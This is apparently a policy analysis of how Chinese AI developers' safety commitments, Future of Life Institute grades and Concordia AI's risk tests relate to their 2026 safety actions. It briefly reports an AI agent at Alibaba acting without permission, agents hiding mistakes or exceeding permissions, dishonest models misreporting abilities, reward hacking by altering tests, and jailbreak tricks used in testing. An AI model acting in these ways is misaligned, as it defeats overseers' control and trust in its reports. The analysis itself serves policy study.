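None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework by June 2026. The Chinese text does not require one, so Alibaba and DeepSeek were not in breach, but Zhipu had breached the Seoul commitments, whose deadline had passed more than a year earlier.

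Companies without a framework still received some credit for having signed safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed these commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, so their credit was probably for signing the Chinese commitments. If so, signing helped their grades whether or not they did anything afterwards. Zhipu and Alibaba also received a little credit for having dedicated safety teams, which the first Chinese commitment requires.

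All three failed on risk assessment because they had published almost nothing that the panel of specialists could assess. The Chinese text does not require them to publish test results, but a year after AIIA's disclosure website opened, the panel still could not find out how these signatories test for dangerous capabilities.

The Chinese signatories did better on current harms, which covers standard safety test results and incident handling. Zhipu and Alibaba both scored higher there than Meta and xAI. The reviewers found Alibaba's test results stronger than expected, credited it for being open about its models' tendency to misbehave, and thought it had properly handled an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. The fourth Chinese commitment requires an incident plan, and Alibaba evidently had some way of responding, but any large cloud company would need one.

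The institute attributes all three companies' ratings largely to China's regulatory environment, not to their own leadership on safety. It calls leaving everything to government guidance "complete passivity" in response to the danger of highly advanced AI.

The grades also show no recent improvement. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Zhipu fell from D to D-, DeepSeek fell from D to F, and Alibaba stayed at D-. Small changes mean little, because the Future of Life Institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had reported one encouraging change at Zhipu, which was sharing more about how it assesses risk than in the previous edition. AIIA had published its members' disclosures between those two editions, so the timing is consistent with the scheme having had an effect. However, the institute found the same improvement at xAI, which is not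 part of the Chinese scheme.

### How far to trust the grades

Like the scores for the White House commitments, the grades depend largely on what companies publish, as the Future of Life Institute concedes. This probably lowers Chinese companies' grades more than American companies' grades, because Chinese companies give much of their safety evidence to regulators rather than the public.

Language may add to the problem, since a reviewer who reads no Chinese depends on what the institute's staff find and translate. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese laws and standards to reduce this bias. One of the seven reviewers, Zeng Yi, also heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and AI Frontiers lists him among the leaders featured on CnAISDA's website. He presumably knows the commitments well, but one reviewer has limited influence on an average.

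The choice of indicators also affects companies' scores. Under voluntary cooperation, the institute counts reports to the G7 process, the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, answers to its own survey, and support for a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. It does not count AIIA's disclosures, so a Chinese company could keep all six of its commitments without improving its score in this category.

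Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) raises a different objection, that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. Readers who don't share the institute's worries might want to ignore its grades for existential safety, but that would raise Anthropic's average more than Zhipu's, so the Chinese companies would look slightly worse by comparison.

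Alibaba and DeepSeek also chose not to answer the survey, where they could have supplied information missing from the public documents. Zhipu did answer, and scored only 0.01 points higher than Alibaba. Not answering therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low grades, although Alibaba might have scored higher if it had replied.

### Testing the models themselves

Tests of a company's models depend much less on what the company publishes. *10 key insights* introduces the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, on which Concordia AI has run such tests since 2025. The platform's first report covered models from 15 leading developers in China and abroad and four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control.

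The platform measures a model's capabilities and its safety. In biology, for example, some tests check whether a model can spot errors in laboratory procedures, and others check how often it refuses harmful requests. In one refusal test, 15 percent of the models turned down more than 80 percent of the harmful biological questions, and 35 percent turned down fewer than 20 percent. Another test applies 31 known tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, and only the Claude and GPT models consistently scored above 80 out of 100. Concordia AI also publishes a risk index for each danger, which lets readers follow a developer's models over time.

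The first report covered the year to autumn 2025, including about nine months after the original 17 companies signed. The risk indices of models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax rose early in that year and then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, but the biology risk index of Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply. All four companies had signed the same text on the same day. The commitments may have helped the three that improved, but they did not ensure improvement.

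In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that frontier models' safeguards against misuse were improving, while their safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that misuse usually begins with a request, which a developer can train a model to recognise and refuse. Loss of control may involve no harmful request, so this training doesn't prevent an agent from hiding a mistake or exceeding its permissions during an ordinary task. Concordia AI uses honesty tests as an early warning of such behaviour, because a dishonest model may misreport its abilities or intentions. In the first report, 30 percent of models scored below 50 out of 100 for honesty.

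The Chinese commitments show the same split. They require red-teaming before every release but mention "uncontrollable elements" only as a subject for research. Companies improved more on misuse because the whole industry understands that problem better. The stronger promises don't explain the improvement, since the platform tracks developers worldwide and most of them never signed the Chinese text.

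Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July, and by August it had reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In the first report, the highest index in each of the four areas had risen by between 17 and 50 percent in a year. Part of the larger increase may come from changes to the tests or the scale, if the new version made any.

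A risk index can rise because models have become more capable, even if developers are as careful as before. In a hypothetical example, a developer's old and new models both refuse 80 percent of requests for help with a cyberattack. When they do help, the old model succeeds in one case in ten and the new one in four. An attacker now gets four times as much useful help, although the safeguards are as good as before. To keep the danger constant, the developer would have to raise the refusal rate to 95 percent, and the Chinese text wouldn't require that.

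### What four developers did in 2026

Several Chinese developers became visibly more cautious in the second half of 2026. Concordia AI reported in September that Zhipu was releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages. A staged release lets a developer see how people misuse a model before everyone has access to it. This is especially valuable if the developer plans to publish the weights, since it cannot recall them. A developer may also stage a release for commercial reasons, since it can charge for access before competitors run the model on their own machines.

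Zhipu has apparently not cited either of the texts it signed as a reason for its actions. The Seoul commitments would be the more natural one to cite, because they concern when a company should hold a model back. But Zhipu had published no thresholds by June, so outsiders could not judge whether GLM-5.3 came close to one.

State pressure may have influenced how these companies release models more than their commitments did. In July 2026 the Commerce Ministry reportedly called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. A company that attended such a meeting would have good reason to release its next model carefully, regardless of what it signed in 2024.

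Moonshot, which did not sign the Chinese commitments, is the clearest example of a developer limiting a dangerous capability. In October it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot had removed cyberattack-related material from its training data and practice environments while keeping general coding skills. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures.

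Removing the data is a sensible choice for an open-weight model. Users can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing requests, but if it never learned certain skills, they have to supply the missing training themselves. Moonshot also published the comparison between the two versions, which shows how much removing the data achieved, while AIIA's pooled summaries contain nothing comparable.

The measure achieved only a modest reduction. K3.1 Pro still did better on the test than its predecessor, so attackers gained a stronger tool than Moonshot had previously released. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Such a limit loosens whenever another developer releases a stronger model, much like the relative thresholds that Stelling and colleagues criticised in Western frameworks.

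ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, signed the commitments in 2024. In October 2026 Seed, the unit that develops ByteDance's models, set up a department for alignment and preparedness. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that Seed was recruiting ten researchers and promised the department computing power comparable to that of its frontier model teams. Seed also planned to seek independent testing, which the Chinese commitments leave optional.

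Seed's safety and alignment department absorbed its Responsible AI team and some of the staff who worked on chat, according to Caijing's *字节跳动Seed单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门* (2026). The department's head, Yan Lin, reports directly to Wu Yonghui, who runs Seed. Wu is in charge of the models, but he also has reason to want them released on time. The department's remit includes agents and the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which none of the 2024 Commitments names.

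Seed gave a commercial reason for the decision, saying that safety and alignment now determine whether a company can deploy its models at scale. The reports of its announcement do not mention the AIIA commitments. ByteDance was also reorganising more widely. In August, TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) described a separate top-level department.

A state-backed newspaper, The Paper, called Seed the first leading Chinese AI laboratory with a standalone department for safety and alignment. The signatories' first commitment has required a specialised team since December 2024. If the newspaper is right, the other signatories presumably meet this commitment with information-security staff or safety researchers inside other departments, as the wording allows.

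DeepSeek has published more about safety than its F grade might suggest, though some of it came too late to count toward it. Concordia AI's newsletter of 15 October covered how DeepSeek reduces reward hacking in agents. Reward hacking means scoring well in training without doing the task, for instance by altering the tests that check a program. Sharing such methods fits the sixth commitment, on frontier research, and also DeepSeek's commercial interests, because customers are unlikely to pay for an agent that cheats.

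The summary of DeepSeek's risk management policy followed on 3 December, nearly two years after the company signed the commitments and five months after the Future of Life Institute had urged it to publish a safety framework. The commitments may have led DeepSeek to write the policy, but they did not call for its risk tiers or its limits on releasing weights.

### Why cause is hard to show

Signatories differ from other companies in ways that would affect their safety work even without the commitments. AIIA's signatories include most of China's largest technology companies, which have more lawyers, more security staff and closer ties with ministries than a typical start-up. If they are more careful than companies that did not sign, their size may be why. Differences in who signs can also make signatories look less careful. In the chemical industry, dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible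 Care.

Official pressure grew over the same period. Besides the registration rules, companies had to deal with the ethics rule of April 2026, the Commerce Ministry's discussions in July and TC260's new guidance in September. Xi Jinping also told the Shanghai conference in July that countries should encourage open source but also make sure AI is secure and controllable (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). A developer that heard both messages might well keep publishing weights while taking more care over what the models could do.

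In October, a week before Moonshot announced its new model, the government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that find software vulnerabilities. Moonshot must have begun filtering the training data earlier, so the published proposal cannot have prompted the filtering, though the company may have known it was coming.

The British and American testing institutes had also examined Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models*, American officials suggested restricting access to Chinese models and accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. Moonshot had good reason to avoid giving officials a second complaint, since it might lose its American customers,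 although better safeguards would not have answered the first, which was about intellectual property.

The timing of the four cases fits these explanations better than it fits the commitments. ByteDance, Moonshot and DeepSeek announced their measures within eight weeks of one another in late 2026, shortly after Zhipu's staged release. The commitments were almost two years old by then. Moonshot had never signed them, yet its rule about the frontier of cyber capability resembles the policy that DeepSeek, a signatory, published six weeks later. Something was evidently pushing the whole industry towards similar measures. The commitments may still have helped, for example by giving safety staff an argument to use with their managers, but there is no public evidence of this.

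### What comparison would come closest

The best available method would compare signatories with similar Chinese developers that did not sign, both before and after December 2024. Both groups face the same laws and much the same foreign pressure. Let S₁ and S₂ be the average safety scores of the signatories' models before and after signing, and N₁ and N₂ the scores of the other companies' models at the same times. The estimated effect of the commitments is then

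(S₂ − S₁) − (N₂ − N₁)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the signatories' average rises from 50 to 65 while the other companies' rises from 52 to 62. The signatories gained 15 points, but they would probably have gained 10 of those without the commitments, so the estimated effect of the commitments is 5 points.

The calculation assumes that the two groups would have improved equally if nobody had signed, which is hard to defend with so few companies. Moonshot and StepFun are the obvious developers of general-purpose models outside the scheme, and one unusual decision at either could change the result. The method would also underestimate the effect of signing if non-signatories copied signatories' practices.

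Finding suitable scores is a smaller problem. CAICT's published results are unsuitable because CAICT usually hides the names, and Concordia AI found that in 2025 the results covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. Concordia AI's own platform covers more dangers but started after the companies had signed. Researchers can get around this by downloading models from before December 2024, where the open weights are still available, and giving them the same tests as current models.

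Researchers could also check whether signatories differ from other companies mainly on the practices they promised. If signatories pulled ahead on red-teaming, which they promised, but not on risk thresholds, the commitments would be a more convincing explanation than a general rise in concern about safety. So far the most detailed change at any signatory is DeepSeek's risk tiers, which concern thresholds, something the signatories did not promise.

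A count of what developers disclose with each new model would help with this comparison, but it would need to name the companies and separate test results from general statements. Concordia AI, which follows the subject closely, released the 2026 edition of its State of AI Safety in China report in July, with an interactive website.

CAICT has better material than any outsider because it holds the answers that companies gave in 2025. It could put the same questions to those companies again, as well as to Moonshot and StepFun, and publish the differences by company name. The comparison would show whether the signatories have done anything since their first answers, but not what signing itself changed, because they had already signed when they first answered.
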